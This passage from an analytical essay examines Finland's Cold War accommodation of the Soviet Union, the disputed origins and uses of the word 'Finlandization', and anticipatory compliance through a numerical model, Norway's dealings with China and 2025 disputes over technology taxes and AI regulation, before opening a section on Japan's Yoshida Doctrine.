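Finland sold much of its timber and paper in western Europe. When Britain, Sweden and five other countries set up the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), Finnish exporters faced tariffs in Britain that their Swedish competitors would soon escape. Kekkonen first obtained Khrushchev's consent to join EFTA and gave Soviet goods the same tariff cuts. Finland then became an associate member in 1961 and a full member only in 1986.

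Finland repeated the exchange in 1973. To secure a free trade agreement with the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, it also signed a cooperation agreement with Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* calls the second agreement economically useless and a token gesture, since both sides knew that the EEC mattered far more. It also suggests that little would have happened if Finland had refused to sign. This may be true, but a Finnish minister in 1973 could not have known it, and Finland gave up little by signing a useless agreement in return for secure access to its main markets.

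Finland also made larger concessions. In 1969 the state power company wanted a West German or American supplier for the country's first commercial nuclear reactors, but the government overruled it and ordered two from the Soviet Union as part of a wider trade deal. Engineers added extra safety and automation systems to them, and Finland bought its next two reactors from Sweden.

The Soviet Union took about a quarter of Finnish exports in 1953, roughly 15% through much of the 1960s, and about a quarter again in the early 1980s. The share had fallen to about 5% by 1991. The second peak came from oil prices and had little to do with politics. Country Studies' *Finland Soviet Union* records that the two countries had traded under barter agreements since 1951. When the price of Soviet oil jumped in the 1970s, Finland therefore had to send more ships, machinery and clothing to pay for it. These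 extra exports protected Finnish factories during western recessions but left some of them with products that nobody else wanted. Even at the peaks, about three-quarters of exports went to other countries, so Moscow could have hurt particular industries by stopping trade but could not have ruined the economy.

### The price at home

The Social Democrats were out of government from the Night Frost until 1966. The conservatives were out from 1966 until 1987, even though they became the second-largest party in 1979. The historian Walter Laqueur concluded that only parties acceptable to Moscow could govern. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* argues instead that Kekkonen's opinion was decisive. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Kekkonen's power to exclude a party depended largely on the belief that he knew what Moscow would tolerate.

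That belief also kept him in office. In January 1973 parliament passed a special law extending his term by four years, so he did not have to stand for election in 1974. As an urgent exception to the constitution, the law needed a five-sixths majority, and it passed by 170 votes to 28. Its supporters argued that keeping Kekkonen would reassure Moscow about the agreement with the EEC. They portrayed opponents, who wanted an ordinary election, as the extreme right. Kekkonen expected Finns to support his way of accommodating the Soviet Union and treated support as a test of patriotism, whereas Paasikivi had asked them to understand why they had to accommodate it.

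Finnish politicians competed for Soviet approval. Many had a regular contact at the Soviet embassy in Helsinki, often an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Finns jokingly called this contact a *kotiryssä*, roughly a "home Russky". Soviet officials learned what was happening inside the parties, while the politician gained a private channel to Moscow and could let rivals know about it. Kekkonen himself used KGB officers this way. Yuri Deryabin, a Soviet diplomat who later became Russia's ambassador, wrote in his memoirs that Finnish politicians knew how Moscow sorted them into friends and enemies, and used the labels against each other.

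Before the presidential election of 1982, the chairman of the Centre Party, formerly the Agrarians, discussed trade deals with Soviet officials that would have helped his party's candidate. Finns instead elected Mauno Koivisto, a Social Democrat. When the talks became known years later, a parliamentary committee rejected charges of treason. All the major parties had used their Soviet contacts, and a prosecution could have exposed many others.

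### Finland on the six domains

| Domain | What Finland kept | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Political system | Its constitution, courts and multiparty elections | A free choice of coalitions, and the presidential election due in 1974 |
| Economic policy | Private ownership and mostly western trade | Marshall aid, and the choice of supplier for some large contracts |
| Foreign policy | Its own diplomacy and a neutrality that the West recognised | Western alliances, and open opposition to Soviet invasions |
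| Defence | A conscript army, and control of its whole territory after 1956 | Weapons and troop numbers beyond the limits of the peace treaty |
| Public speech | An uncensored private life and access to western culture | Frank public criticism of the Soviet Union, especially in the 1970s |
| Ability to leave | A treaty with an expiry date | Any safe way to use it while the Soviet Union was strong |

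Finland did best in defence, even though it had signed a military treaty with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union returned Porkkala in 1956, more than thirty years early, and no foreign troops remained after that. In foreign policy, Finland abstained when the United Nations General Assembly condemned the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Afghanistan. Finnish diplomats told critics that a protest would not have helped the victims. This argument has some force, since the West had not sent troops to Hungary either, but it doesn't explain why Finns criticised American foreign policy so freely.

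The political system is the hardest domain to judge. Finns could vote against the government and often did, and no Soviet official chose their ministers. But voters could not be sure that a party with enough seats would be allowed into government, and Urho Kekkonen remained president for a quarter of a century. Much of this damage came from Finns who used Soviet power for their own ends, and a different president might have limited it. The damage was still a result of dependence, because Kekkonen could not have presented himself as indispensable without the Soviet Union next door.

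### Why Moscow stopped where it did

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* argues that Finland could bargain in 1948 only because it had fought successfully during the war. The fate of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania offers some support, since they admitted Soviet garrisons in 1939 without fighting and Moscow annexed them the next year. But Poland fought too and still became a satellite, so willingness to fight was not enough. The Finnish army had kept the Red Army out, so Paasikivi could make clear that Moscow would have to use force to get more than he offered. According to Country Studies, Soviet leaders were reluctant to use force in the tense spring of 1948.

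Geography made the army's task easier, because Finland, unlike Poland, did not lie on the road to Berlin. By the late summer of 1944 Stalin needed his divisions for the advance on Germany, and the Finns had made it hard to push further without heavy losses. It is therefore impossible to say how much of Finland's escape was due to its soldiers and how much to Soviet priorities. Stalin could almost certainly have taken the country if he had been willing to commit the troops and accept the losses.

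Soviet priorities also explain why later pressure rose and fell. Möttölä finds that Moscow tolerated Finnish neutrality more readily when its relations with the West were good. Khrushchev gave back Porkkala when he wanted to advertise peaceful coexistence, Moscow sent its 1961 note during the Berlin crisis, and the stricter wording on neutrality followed the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Finland's policy towards Moscow changed much less over these years, so it cannot explain most of the variation.

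Sweden's neutrality may also have helped, because a Soviet takeover of Finland could have pushed Sweden into the western alliance. This explanation fits 1961, when Kekkonen used Scandinavian fears as an argument and Khrushchev accepted it. It is less convincing for 1948, when NATO did not yet exist and Norway and Denmark had not chosen sides. Finnish officials disliked the idea of an automatic "Nordic balance", which would have made Finland's choices depend on how its neighbours were expected to react.

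Diplomacy mattered within these limits. The Finns obtained a treaty that Hungary and Romania, with Soviet troops on their soil, could not have demanded. It is less clear whether the Finns could have refused Moscow more often afterwards. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* argues that Moscow retreated whenever they stood firm, and that they did so too rarely. The refusal of joint exercises is good evidence for the first claim. But Finnish leaders probably refused when they expected Moscow to accept it, so their successes are weak evidence of what Moscow would have done if Kekkonen had stood by Fagerholm in 1958.

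## Is "Finlandization" a description or an accusation?

Most people who used the word "Finlandization" during the Cold War did so mainly to warn West Germans, and later other NATO members, that they could end up like Finland. Many Finns therefore took it as an insult, while some foreign admirers thought it described a sensible policy.

### Who coined it

Writers usually connect the word "Finlandization" with three men. The earliest is Karl Gruber, Austria's foreign minister, who reportedly warned his government in 1953 not to follow the Finnish example. Walter Laqueur points out in *The Political Psychology of Appeasement* that Gruber described the phenomenon without naming it.

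Richard Löwenthal, a political scientist in West Berlin, has a better claim to coining the word, but sources differ on when he first used it. History Today's *Finland and Finlandization* says he coined it in 1961, after the Berlin crisis. Fred Singleton (1981), in *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'*, cites an article by Löwenthal in the magazine *Encounter* from December 1962. Löwenthal told *Time* in 1974 that he might have first used it in 1966, when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, proposed dissolving all military blocs. The 1962 article is the best evidence, because readers can check it, while Löwenthal was relying on memory in 1974. Even so, Singleton calls him only one of the first academics to use the word.

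Franz Josef Strauss, the Bavarian conservative leader, helped to make the term "Finlandization" famous, though he didn't coin it. He used it against Ostpolitik, Willy Brandt's policy of improving West Germany's relations with the Soviet bloc. According to David Arter's *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* (2022), the newspapers *Die Welt* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* also attacked the "Finlandisierung" of West Germany.

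These accounts are mostly consistent. Austrians discussed the idea in the 1950s, Löwenthal and others were using the word by the early 1960s, and German conservatives popularised it later in the decade. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* places the word itself in the Austrian debate, which would make the word older than Löwenthal's article, but it quotes no example from that time.

### A warning to West Germany

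Brandt's critics feared that American troops would leave Europe and that West Germany would then have to adapt its policies to Soviet wishes. The American press extended the warning to the whole region. In July 1972 a *Newsweek* editor wrote that western Europe risked Soviet domination of its foreign affairs, a passage quoted in *Finlandization Is Not a Curse Word*. NATO spokesmen used the term in much the same way, as George Quester (1990) notes in *Finlandization as a Problem or an Opportunity?*

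In 1979, the deputy editor of Britain's *Sunday Telegraph* worried that Tony Benn, a left-wing Labour politician, might become prime minister and cooperate with Soviet plans. Jeffrey Herf (1983) wrote that the charge of "self-Finlandization" would prove correct if liberal and left-wing opinion in Britain and West Germany ignored the growth of Soviet military power.

In November 1968 *Suomenmaa*, the newspaper of President Kekkonen's party, complained that disparaging statements about Finnish foreign policy came from West Germany more than from anywhere else. This was the year before Brandt became chancellor.

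The warning did not come true. West Germany stayed in NATO and accepted new American missiles in 1983 despite Soviet threats and huge protests at home. Strauss's supporters could reply that such warnings helped the country resist Soviet pressure, which is possible but hard to test.

### Laqueur and his critics

Laqueur, an American historian born in Germany, made the best-known case against Finland's policy in the magazine *Commentary* in December 1977. He defined Finlandization as a process in which a country loses sovereignty under the cloak of friendly relations with the Soviet Union. He wrote that Finland could not oppose major Soviet initiatives abroad, and its army had to stay within Soviet limits. Only parties that Moscow approved could govern, and Finns had to censor themselves. Moscow also expected close trade, but pressed for it less consistently. Finns also had to deny that the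 relationship was unusual.

This last item makes the charge hard to answer, because a Finn who denies it seems to confirm it. But Laqueur was more careful than many who borrowed his argument. He acknowledged that Finland had free elections, ten parties and no political prisoners, and he thought concessions in foreign policy alone might have been bearable. He objected mainly that Kekkonen also expected parties, newspapers and private citizens to behave "responsibly". He was harsher about western Europeans, who in his view were starting to behave like Finns without Finland's excuse.

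His evidence for that was thin. He cited Soviet pressure on Spain to stay out of NATO and on European governments to deny facilities to Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet bloc. But pressure alone doesn't show that anyone gave way, and Spain joined NATO in 1982.

George Kennan, the American diplomat who had proposed containing the Soviet Union in the 1940s, praised the Finns for their "composure and firmness" and objected to a term that made their conduct sound humiliating. Walter Mondale, the American vice president, said in Helsinki that the word was too emotional for accurate communication. Laqueur, in *A Postscript on Finlandization*, quoted both men with some irritation and noted that most Finnish commentators had defended the policy less fiercely than its western admirers. His own complaint was about Finland's domestic politics, which Kennan's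 praise did not address.

Singleton, a British scholar who had visited Finland regularly since 1949, argued that critics had misrepresented the 1948 treaty. He showed that Finland traded mainly with the West, citing figures for the first nine months of 1980, when the Soviet bloc took 18% of its exports and the EEC and EFTA took 64%. He also addressed domestic politics, citing the conservatives' large gains in the 1979 election as a sign that Finland was not becoming Soviet.

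But the conservatives remained in opposition after that election. Finnish politicians attributed such exclusions to "general reasons", which Arter translates as disapproval in high places. Singleton himself quotes Kekkonen telling members of parliament in 1960 that whoever was against him was against friendship with the Soviet Union. That slogan is hard to read as ordinary democratic politics, and Singleton's evidence on trade and the treaty does not explain it.

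The two sides also disagree about whether Finland officially objected to Soviet invasions. Singleton writes that the Finnish government called for Soviet troops to leave Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1980 but avoided criticizing the Soviet Union directly. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* says Finland was officially silent about both invasions. Finland's abstention in the United Nations vote on Afghanistan does not settle this, because a government can abstain and still issue a mild statement.

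Finnish officials reacted to the term in different ways. Max Jakobson, a former ambassador to the United Nations, called it a "kind of character assassination" in 1980, as James Kirchick recalls in *Finlandization is Not a Solution for Ukraine* (2014). Yet Jakobson also believed that the danger to Finland in the 1970s came from submission and compliance at home, so he could reject the word as a foreigner's insult and still accept much of what it described. Kekkonen tried to make the word less insulting. In 1977 he said that if Finlandization meant political compromise with the Soviet Union, all of Finland's post-war foreign policy had been Finlandized, and Finns were satisfied with the results.

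After the Soviet collapse, Laqueur cited newly opened Communist Party files as proof that Moscow had paid millions of marks to leading supporters of Kekkonen's policy, for election campaigns and personal use. Such payments would show corruption, but not that money determined the policy. Laqueur conceded that Kekkonen might have acted the same way without any Soviet money.

### Two Finnish words

Finnish has two words for what English calls Finlandization. *Suomettaminen* is what a great power does to a small neighbour to influence its politics and restrict its choices. *Suomettuminen* is what the small state does to itself when it adjusts its policy to prevent a hostile reaction it anticipates. Arter takes this distinction from another Finnish scholar and uses both meanings.

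Finland's withdrawal from Nordek, a planned Nordic economic community, is an example of the first. Kekkonen wanted Finland to join, but according to Arter, Moscow ruled it out in March 1970.

President Koivisto's response to the Baltic independence movements is closer to the second. In January 1991 he told journalists that Finland would not interfere in an internal Soviet matter, and that even economic aid might look like a political statement against the Soviet Union. When Soviet forces killed 14 people in the Lithuanian capital a few days later, he still would not take sides, whereas Sweden's foreign minister wrote to his Soviet counterpart to express regret. Critics in Finland call this sort of caution "post-Finlandization", a habit that outlasted the danger. But the danger had not entirely passed in January 1991, because the Soviet Union still existed and had just used force nearby.

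### Ideal type and historical case

In *The Finlandization of Finland* (2016), Tuomas Forsberg and Matti Pesu distinguish the ideal type from the historical model. In social science, an ideal type is a simplified description that researchers compare with real cases, not something they recommend. *Finland Foreign Policy Change in Europe Since 1991*, which cites their article, defines Finlandization as "adaptive acquiescence", in which a weaker state puts up with infringements by a stronger one to protect its key interests. For Finland, these were independence, democracy and access to western markets.

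Finland itself only partly fits this definition. It gave up something minor to protect a key interest when it signed a useless agreement with Comecon to secure free trade with the West. But when parliament extended Kekkonen's term without an election, it damaged democracy, one of the interests the policy was supposed to protect.

Arter regards Finlandization as uniquely Finnish and rejects the idea of a "Finnish model" for other countries. That is reasonable if "model" means a set of instructions, because another state cannot copy Finland's geography or war record. But the ideal type can still be useful for comparing countries, including for showing where they differ from Finland.

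### Advice for Ukraine

Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former American national security adviser, proposed a "Finland option" for Ukraine in the *Financial Times* on 22 February 2014, days before Russian forces seized Crimea. Henry Kissinger, another former adviser, recommended Finland's example in the *Washington Post* on 5 March. He wanted Ukraine to be fiercely independent and have close ties with the West, but to avoid institutional hostility towards Russia.

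Several retired Finnish diplomats replied that their country's history was too different from Ukraine's. Finland had spent seven centuries under the Swedish crown and only one under the tsars, so its political culture was more western. This may be true, but it is little evidence of whether Russia would respect Ukrainian neutrality. Tapio Juntunen, in *Helsinki Syndrome* (2017), objected to arguing by analogy. He thought the comparison made an unfamiliar crisis look familiar and encouraged readers to treat great-power politics as governed by fixed laws.

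A stronger objection is that Ukraine had already made the main concession. A law passed under President Viktor Yanukovych barred it from joining military alliances, and Ukraine kept this non-aligned status until December 2014, after Russia had taken Crimea. Defenders of the Finland option could answer that Moscow expected the new government in Kyiv to change course, but the promise of neutrality had still not been enough to protect the country.

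The idea returned in February 2022, when Emmanuel Macron travelled to Moscow and Kyiv to try to prevent a full-scale invasion. Journalists reported that he had called Finlandization one of the models on the table, but he denied having used the term. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, described his remarks as "apparently misquoted". These accounts therefore don't establish that he proposed the idea to Ukraine.

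Finns interviewed in Helsinki that week disliked the suggestion. The Japan Times' *Finns refute Finlandization* (2022) likens the idea to an older imperial politics in which large states used small ones as pawns. The Finnish analyst Pekka Virkki, in *"Finlandization" was malignant for Finland and might be even worse for Ukraine*, argued that the policy was tied to elite corruption. Ukrainians had risen against corrupt rule in 2014, so he thought Finlandization would undo what they had fought for.

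Ukrainians also rejected the model, but they did not rule out neutrality. At talks in Istanbul in March 2022, their negotiators offered to stay out of alliances if other states guaranteed Ukraine's security, something the West never did for Finland.

People disagree about the word partly because they use it for different things. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* notes that Brzezinski and Kissinger were thinking of foreign policy, whereas Finns remember what happened to their domestic politics. It also warns that a Finlandized Ukraine is more likely in the 2040s or 2050s than now, because Finns became most accommodating after a generation that had not fought the Soviet Union grew up.

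### The word since then

People judge Finlandization partly by comparing it with their own situation. For West Germans in the 1970s it meant losing freedom, but many people in the Soviet satellites would have gained from it. In 1990 Quester saw positive possibilities in it for the Baltic republics, which were still part of the Soviet Union.

More recent writers have mostly gone back to using the term as an accusation. In *The Specter of Finlandization*, the former American diplomat Ronald Asmus applied it to the countries between NATO and Russia. In *A lion in a cage*, the Finnish-Estonian novelist Sofi Oksanen applied it to Europe as a whole. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election and promised a quick end to the war in Ukraine, commentators feared that he would force Finlandized status on the country. In March 2026, The Globalist's *Finlandization* held up today's Finland, now a member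 of NATO, as an example to Europe and claimed that Germany was the country still Finlandized.

British officials applied the word to technology as early as 1975. A Foreign Office planning paper, quoted by the Finnish historian Juhana Aunesluoma in *Finlandization* (2023), suggested that the Soviet Union's growing dependence on western technology and goods was "a kind of Finlandisation in reverse". The officials reasoned that Soviet citizens had come to expect a better life, and that their leaders had fewer choices because they could not provide it without western imports. The Soviet Union nevertheless invaded Afghanistan four years later. It could often find another supplier when one western government refused to sell, and its leaders were willing to let consumers go without.

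### A fair test

Anyone who calls a country Finlandized should be able to say what the stronger state demanded, what the weaker one conceded, and what would probably have happened if the weaker one had refused. The first two are clear for Nordek, since Moscow objected and Finland withdrew. The third is less certain, because Denmark and Norway were more interested in joining the EEC, and the plan might have failed even if Finland had stayed.

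Strauss's charge against Brandt is weaker. Moscow wanted West Germany to accept Europe's post-war borders, and Brandt did so in 1970. But his country stayed in NATO and gave up claims it could not enforce. Without the treaties, the borders would almost certainly have stayed where they were. The Globalist's charge against Germany has a more basic flaw, since the Globalist criticizes illusions about Russia and poor military preparation but identifies no Russian demand that Germany obeyed.

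By the same standard, a government that runs its tax office on an American AI model is not Finlandized merely because it bought the model. A critic would need to point to a policy the government changed or dropped to keep access to the model.

The test is hardest to apply when the stronger state has demanded nothing. Koivisto's caution in 1991 counts as Finlandization only if he held back because he feared Moscow's reaction. His remark about economic aid suggests he did, but leaders are not usually so frank.

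## Why do small states comply before anyone asks them to?

Governments often practice anticipatory compliance, which means doing what they expect a stronger state to want before it asks. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described the general pattern in the 1930s and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. For example, if a minister drops a bill because he expects parliament to reject it, parliament has influenced him even though no member has spoken against the bill.

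The Danish political scientist Hans Mouritzen reasoned similarly in his 1988 theory of adaptive acquiescence, in which a weak state gives way to protect its key interests. The theory is general, so other small states in Finland's position should behave much as Finland did. *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* instead endorses Tapio Juntunen's argument that Finnish leaders chose their policy deliberately. Both could be right, since a powerful neighbour can make some caution sensible and still leave politicians to decide how much.

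### Why uncertainty can make concessions larger

Suppose a small state has six policies that annoy a powerful neighbour. The government would lose one unit of whatever it values for each policy it dropped, and 20 units if it were punished. If it knows that the neighbour will punish it unless it drops four, it drops four. But suppose it knows only that the neighbour requires two, four or six, each equally likely, so that the average requirement is still four.

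| Policies dropped | Chance of punishment | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 0 + 20 = 20 |
| 2 | Two in three | 2 + 13.3 = 15.3 |
| 4 | One in three | 4 + 6.7 = 10.7 |
| 6 | None | 6 |

The government drops all six because it expects to lose least that way. The neighbour gets more than if it had demanded four, and it doesn't have to threaten anyone. If the neighbour required only two, the government has made four unnecessary concessions and will never find out, because it never tries stopping at two.

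The result depends on how severe the punishment is. If the punishment were a loss of only five units, a government that knew the requirement was four would still comply. The uncertain government would concede nothing, because it would rather lose five units than give up six to be safe. Vagueness therefore helps a strong state when its punishment is severe, but a state that can impose only mild penalties does better to say what it wants.

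Finns had severe punishments to fear. Their 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union provided for military consultations, which Moscow proposed in the Note Crisis of 1961. *From Finlandisation* describes Finland's caution as essentially a way of avoiding these consultations. Nobody in Helsinki knew exactly what would prompt Moscow to propose them, so it made sense to avoid anything that might.

### What Finns suppressed, and who asked

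Moscow did ask for some of the early censorship. Under Soviet pressure after the 1944 armistice, Finnish public libraries withdrew books, mostly propaganda from before and during the war, although readers could still buy them second-hand. In 1958 the publisher of the memoirs of Yrjö Leino, the former communist interior minister, withdrew the book on a Soviet demand just before publication, and it was not published until 1991.

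The law also encouraged caution. The 1947 peace treaty prohibited anti-Soviet propaganda, and from April 1948 a journalist who slandered a foreign state could go to prison for two years if the president chose to press charges. Editors therefore had to guess what the president would tolerate, which depended on his own guess about what Moscow would accept.

By the 1970s Finns were censoring material without any Soviet request that historians know of. The state film board banned the Finnish-born director Caspar Wrede's film of *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, Alexander Solzhenitsyn's novella about a Soviet labour camp. The board's director said that the film would harm relations with the Soviet Union. Up North's *Manipulated Minds* recounts that when Swedish television broadcast the film, Finland shut down the channels that carried it on the Åland Islands, which lie between the two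 countries.

Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, a history of the Soviet camps, had similar trouble in 1974. His Finnish publisher, Tammi, refused it, although it had published *Ivan Denisovich* in 1963 with a letter S made of barbed wire on the cover. The Finnish film curator Alanen (2012) attributes the refusal to an atmosphere of political caution. Up North says that President Kekkonen and his prime minister, Kalevi Sorsa, prevented publication and that Tammi gave in to them. In both accounts Finns were responsible for the refusal, but the accounts differ on how much choice Tammi had.

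The book reached Finnish readers anyway. The translator, Esa Adrian, took his manuscript to Sweden, where a publisher printed the first volume in 1974. A small firm in Tampere, Finland, published the second in 1976, and the translation was complete by 1978, according to Books from Finland's *Solzhenitsyn and Silberfeldt*. Alanen (2011), who lived in Tampere then, remembers it as the most prominently displayed book in the city. He had read Orwell and Koestler as a schoolboy in the 1960s and found anti-Soviet books easy to get in shops and libraries. If Tammi's directors feared a severe Soviet reaction, they probably overestimated it, though a large publisher may have had more to lose than a small one.

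The Finnish media historian Esko Salminen separates passive self-censorship, in which journalists avoid criticism because they fear Soviet reprisals, from active self-censorship, in which they hold back for political advantage. He studied how Finnish papers covered Solzhenitsyn's exile, the invasion of Afghanistan and events in the Baltic republics. English Phrasings' *The Silent Estate?* summarises his finding that many newspaper editors censored themselves to preserve press freedom. They could reasonably argue that if they avoided provoking Moscow, the government would have less reason to impose stricter rules. From outside, though, this restraint looked much like a loss of press freedom.

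Finnish officials put pressure on journalists as well. A reporter who began his career in 1986 recalls on the website Migrant Tales that the foreign ministry warned him several times about questioning Finland's foreign policy and writing about Soviet human rights abuses. One official threatened to blacklist him. The reporter was responding to an explicit threat, though the official may have been guessing at what the Soviets wanted.

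The dispute over former president Paasikivi's diaries shows how hard it can be to separate Finnish wishes from Soviet ones. When the diaries were ready for publication in 1985, several Finnish politicians and academics wanted to block them because of their bitter remarks about the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador and President Koivisto also tried to stop them, according to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. Both volumes came out anyway, and Moscow protested but did nothing more. Those who wanted to suppress the diaries were right that Moscow opposed publication, but they overestimated the danger.

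In January 1986 the film board banned *Born American*, an action film about three young Americans who stray into the Soviet Union. Mosey's *Anti-Soviet film gives red faces* describes it as the first Finnish-made film since 1931 to be refused for political reasons. A court overturned the ban, and a cut version opened that December. Two decades later, the historian Juhani Suomi revealed that the Soviet ambassador had dictated the ban, which until then had looked like another case of Finns censoring themselves. Evidence of a similar request about *Ivan Denisovich* could still turn up in an archive.

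### Using Moscow against a rival

Uncertainty about Soviet wishes also gave power to any Finn who claimed to know them. Politicians could damage a rival by calling him "untrustworthy in foreign policy terms", which might end his chances of office. In the 1970s such judgements kept three non-socialist parties out of government: the conservatives, the populist Rural Party and the Christian League. Foreign observers took Moscow's influence for granted. *"Finlandization" in Action* (Ekedahl, 1972), a study for American intelligence, devoted a section to the Soviet "veto" in Finnish domestic affairs.

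Soviet officials did not always agree on whom to veto. Before the 1979 election, *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, published an article against the Finnish conservatives, probably written by the Soviet ambassador. *From Finlandisation* recounts that his colleague Viktor Vladimirov, a KGB officer at the embassy, would apparently have accepted them in government. Anyone who wanted to keep the conservatives out of government could therefore present the stricter view as Moscow's.

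Kekkonen's supporters often called his critics fascists. The economist Tauno Tiusanen, who had described the poor state of the Soviet economy, was among those who felt they had to leave Finland. In 1973 Kekkonen claimed that Finland could have avoided the Winter War by signing a treaty with Moscow in 1938. Schoolbooks gradually adopted more of the Soviet view of Finnish history. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* attributes this mainly to Finns' own political games rather than Soviet pressure. In the numerical example, politicians who benefited from caution had a strong incentive to say that the neighbour required six concessions, even if they suspected it would accept two.

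### Telling compliance from agreement

Finns may have kept quiet about the Soviet Union for several reasons. Some young radicals, angry about the Vietnam War, sincerely admired it. Other people were protecting their careers or had little interest in foreign affairs. Deterrence may also have played a part even when the Soviet Union made no threat, because it works best when the stronger state never has to make one.

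One useful test is whether people would have behaved differently if the stronger state had wanted something else or had been unable to punish them. Private papers written at the time can help answer this. Paasikivi's diaries show that he often resented the Soviet Union while publicly telling Finns to respect its interests, so his restraint was not agreement. The conservative member of parliament Ben Zyskowicz later said of the period that "it was necessary to deny the truth", but such testimony is weaker evidence because almost anyone had a reason to claim, after the Soviet collapse, that he had disagreed all along.

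Researchers can also check whether behaviour changes when the danger passes. Leino's memoirs appeared in the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and Finnish television showed *Ivan Denisovich* in 1996. A sincere admirer of the Soviet system might have changed his mind in those years too, so this evidence is stronger when behaviour changes quickly. Researchers can compare people with different amounts to lose as well. If publishers with Soviet business turned down books that similar publishers without it accepted, fear of losing that business would explain the refusals better than shared opinion would.

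### Norway and the Dalai Lama

Economists have measured the cost of defying China in two cases. In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government does not choose the winner. China still froze high-level political contacts with Norway and suspended talks on a trade agreement. It never announced trade sanctions, but its inspectors began checking Norwegian salmon more strictly.

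The Norwegian economist Ivar Kolstad estimated the damage with a synthetic control. He constructed an artificial Norway that never awarded the prize by combining countries whose exports to China had followed a similar path. Compared with it, the real Norway lost between $780 million and $1.3 billion in direct exports to China from 2011 to 2013, well under 1% of its total exports in those years. Bjørnar Sverdrup-Thygeson, a Norwegian China specialist, argued that such punishments do less economic harm than is commonly believed, and pointed out that Norway's total exports to China continued to grow. Both findings can be true, because exports can grow and still be lower than they would have been otherwise. But some salmon reached China through other countries, so the direct export figure probably overstates the loss.

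Norway's government still became more careful. When the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, visited Oslo in May 2014, ministers refused to meet him, saying they wanted to repair relations with China. This was anticipatory compliance, though after nearly four years of punishment they could easily predict Beijing's reaction. In December 2016 the two countries restored normal relations on explicit terms, with Norway declaring that it would not support actions that undermined China's core interests.

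The economists Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann studied whether meeting the Dalai Lama reduces a country's exports to China. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade from factors such as the size of two economies and the distance between them, and applied it to 159 countries from 1991 to 2008. Leaders might avoid such meetings when they have more trade at stake, which would distort a simple comparison. To correct for this, Fuchs and Klann predicted meetings from the number of Tibet support groups in each country and the Dalai Lama's travel patterns. They found that a meeting with a head of state or government cut exports to China by roughly 8% to 17%, depending on the method. The effect appeared only after Hu Jintao became China's leader in 2002, fell mainly on machinery and transport equipment, and disappeared by the second year after a meeting.

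These studies measure punishment for meeting the Dalai Lama, not compliance. Governments that expected the worst punishment probably avoided him, so the studies have the least data on the countries where fear was strongest. The losses were temporary and fairly small, at least in trade. If leaders stayed away because they expected lasting economic harm, they overestimated the danger, but they may have worried more about losing access to Beijing.

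### Technology rules since 2025

Canada dropped its digital services tax in response to an open threat. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, which fell mainly on large American technology companies. Canada gave way two days later, hours before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed.

New Zealand had abandoned its own planned digital tax the month before. Trump had threatened tariffs in February on countries with such taxes, but had not singled out New Zealand. Its government said it preferred an international agreement. That may have been true, but the American warning had also made a national tax riskier, so New Zealand's decision falls somewhere between anticipating a demand and responding to a threat.

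Britain may have complied before being asked when it delayed a bill to regulate AI. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had put off the bill because they wanted to align themselves with the Trump administration. The report relied on unnamed Labour sources and described no American demand that Britain drop the bill. Ministers also feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies, and might have delayed the bill for that reason alone. A government worried about losing access to American AI could act the same way without saying so.

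The evidence about the European Union is weaker. In the same month, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The announcement came in the same week that the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason, and the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal. The directive had been stuck for more than two years, so the timing alone does not show that the Commission was trying to please the United States.

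## What did Japan gain and give up under American protection?

Finland's leaders spent the Cold War keeping Soviet troops out, whereas most of Japan's leaders wanted the American troops already in their country to stay. The United States occupied Japan in 1945, and the constitution it drafted a year later renounced war and armed forces. Shigeru Yoshida, a former diplomat who was prime minister for most of 1946 to 1954, therefore had to negotiate the end of the occupation for a country without an army. By then the Americans were fighting in Korea from bases in Japan, and they intended to keep those bases.

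### A bargain named afterwards

Japan let the United States keep its bases in Japan and sided with it in diplomacy. In return, Japan got protection, needed only small forces of its own, and could sell in the American market. The United States also sponsored Japan's entry in 1955 into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the rules of world trade. By the mid-1980s the United States was buying more than a third of Japan's exports.

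Scholars call this bargain the Yoshida Doctrine. Sugiyama cites a definition by the political scientist Masataka Kōsaka, in which Japan relies on the alliance for security, keeps a low capacity for self-defence, and spends what it saves on becoming a trading nation. Yoshida never announced such a doctrine. *Deconstructing the 'Yoshida Doctrine'* (Hoshiro 2022) traces the term to another political scientist, Masashi Nishihara, who introduced it in 1978 to answer critics who thought Japan had no strategy (Sugiyama dates it to 1977). It caught on in the 1980s, when Americans were complaining that Japan got a free ride and a doctrine with a respected founder made low defence spending easier to justify. In 1981 one congressman proposed that Japan pay the United States 2% of its national product a year for its security.

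Hoshiro thinks historians should drop the term "Yoshida Doctrine". Yoshida wanted a proper army once Japan could afford one, and his rivals, who had demanded rearmament while in opposition, followed much the same policy once they took office. The Diplomat's *Intensifying China-US Rivalry Imperils the Yoshida Doctrine* (2023) also attributes the policy to Yoshida's limited choices. If they are right, the bargain was less a result of Yoshida's foresight than of how few choices any Japanese leader had in the 1950s.

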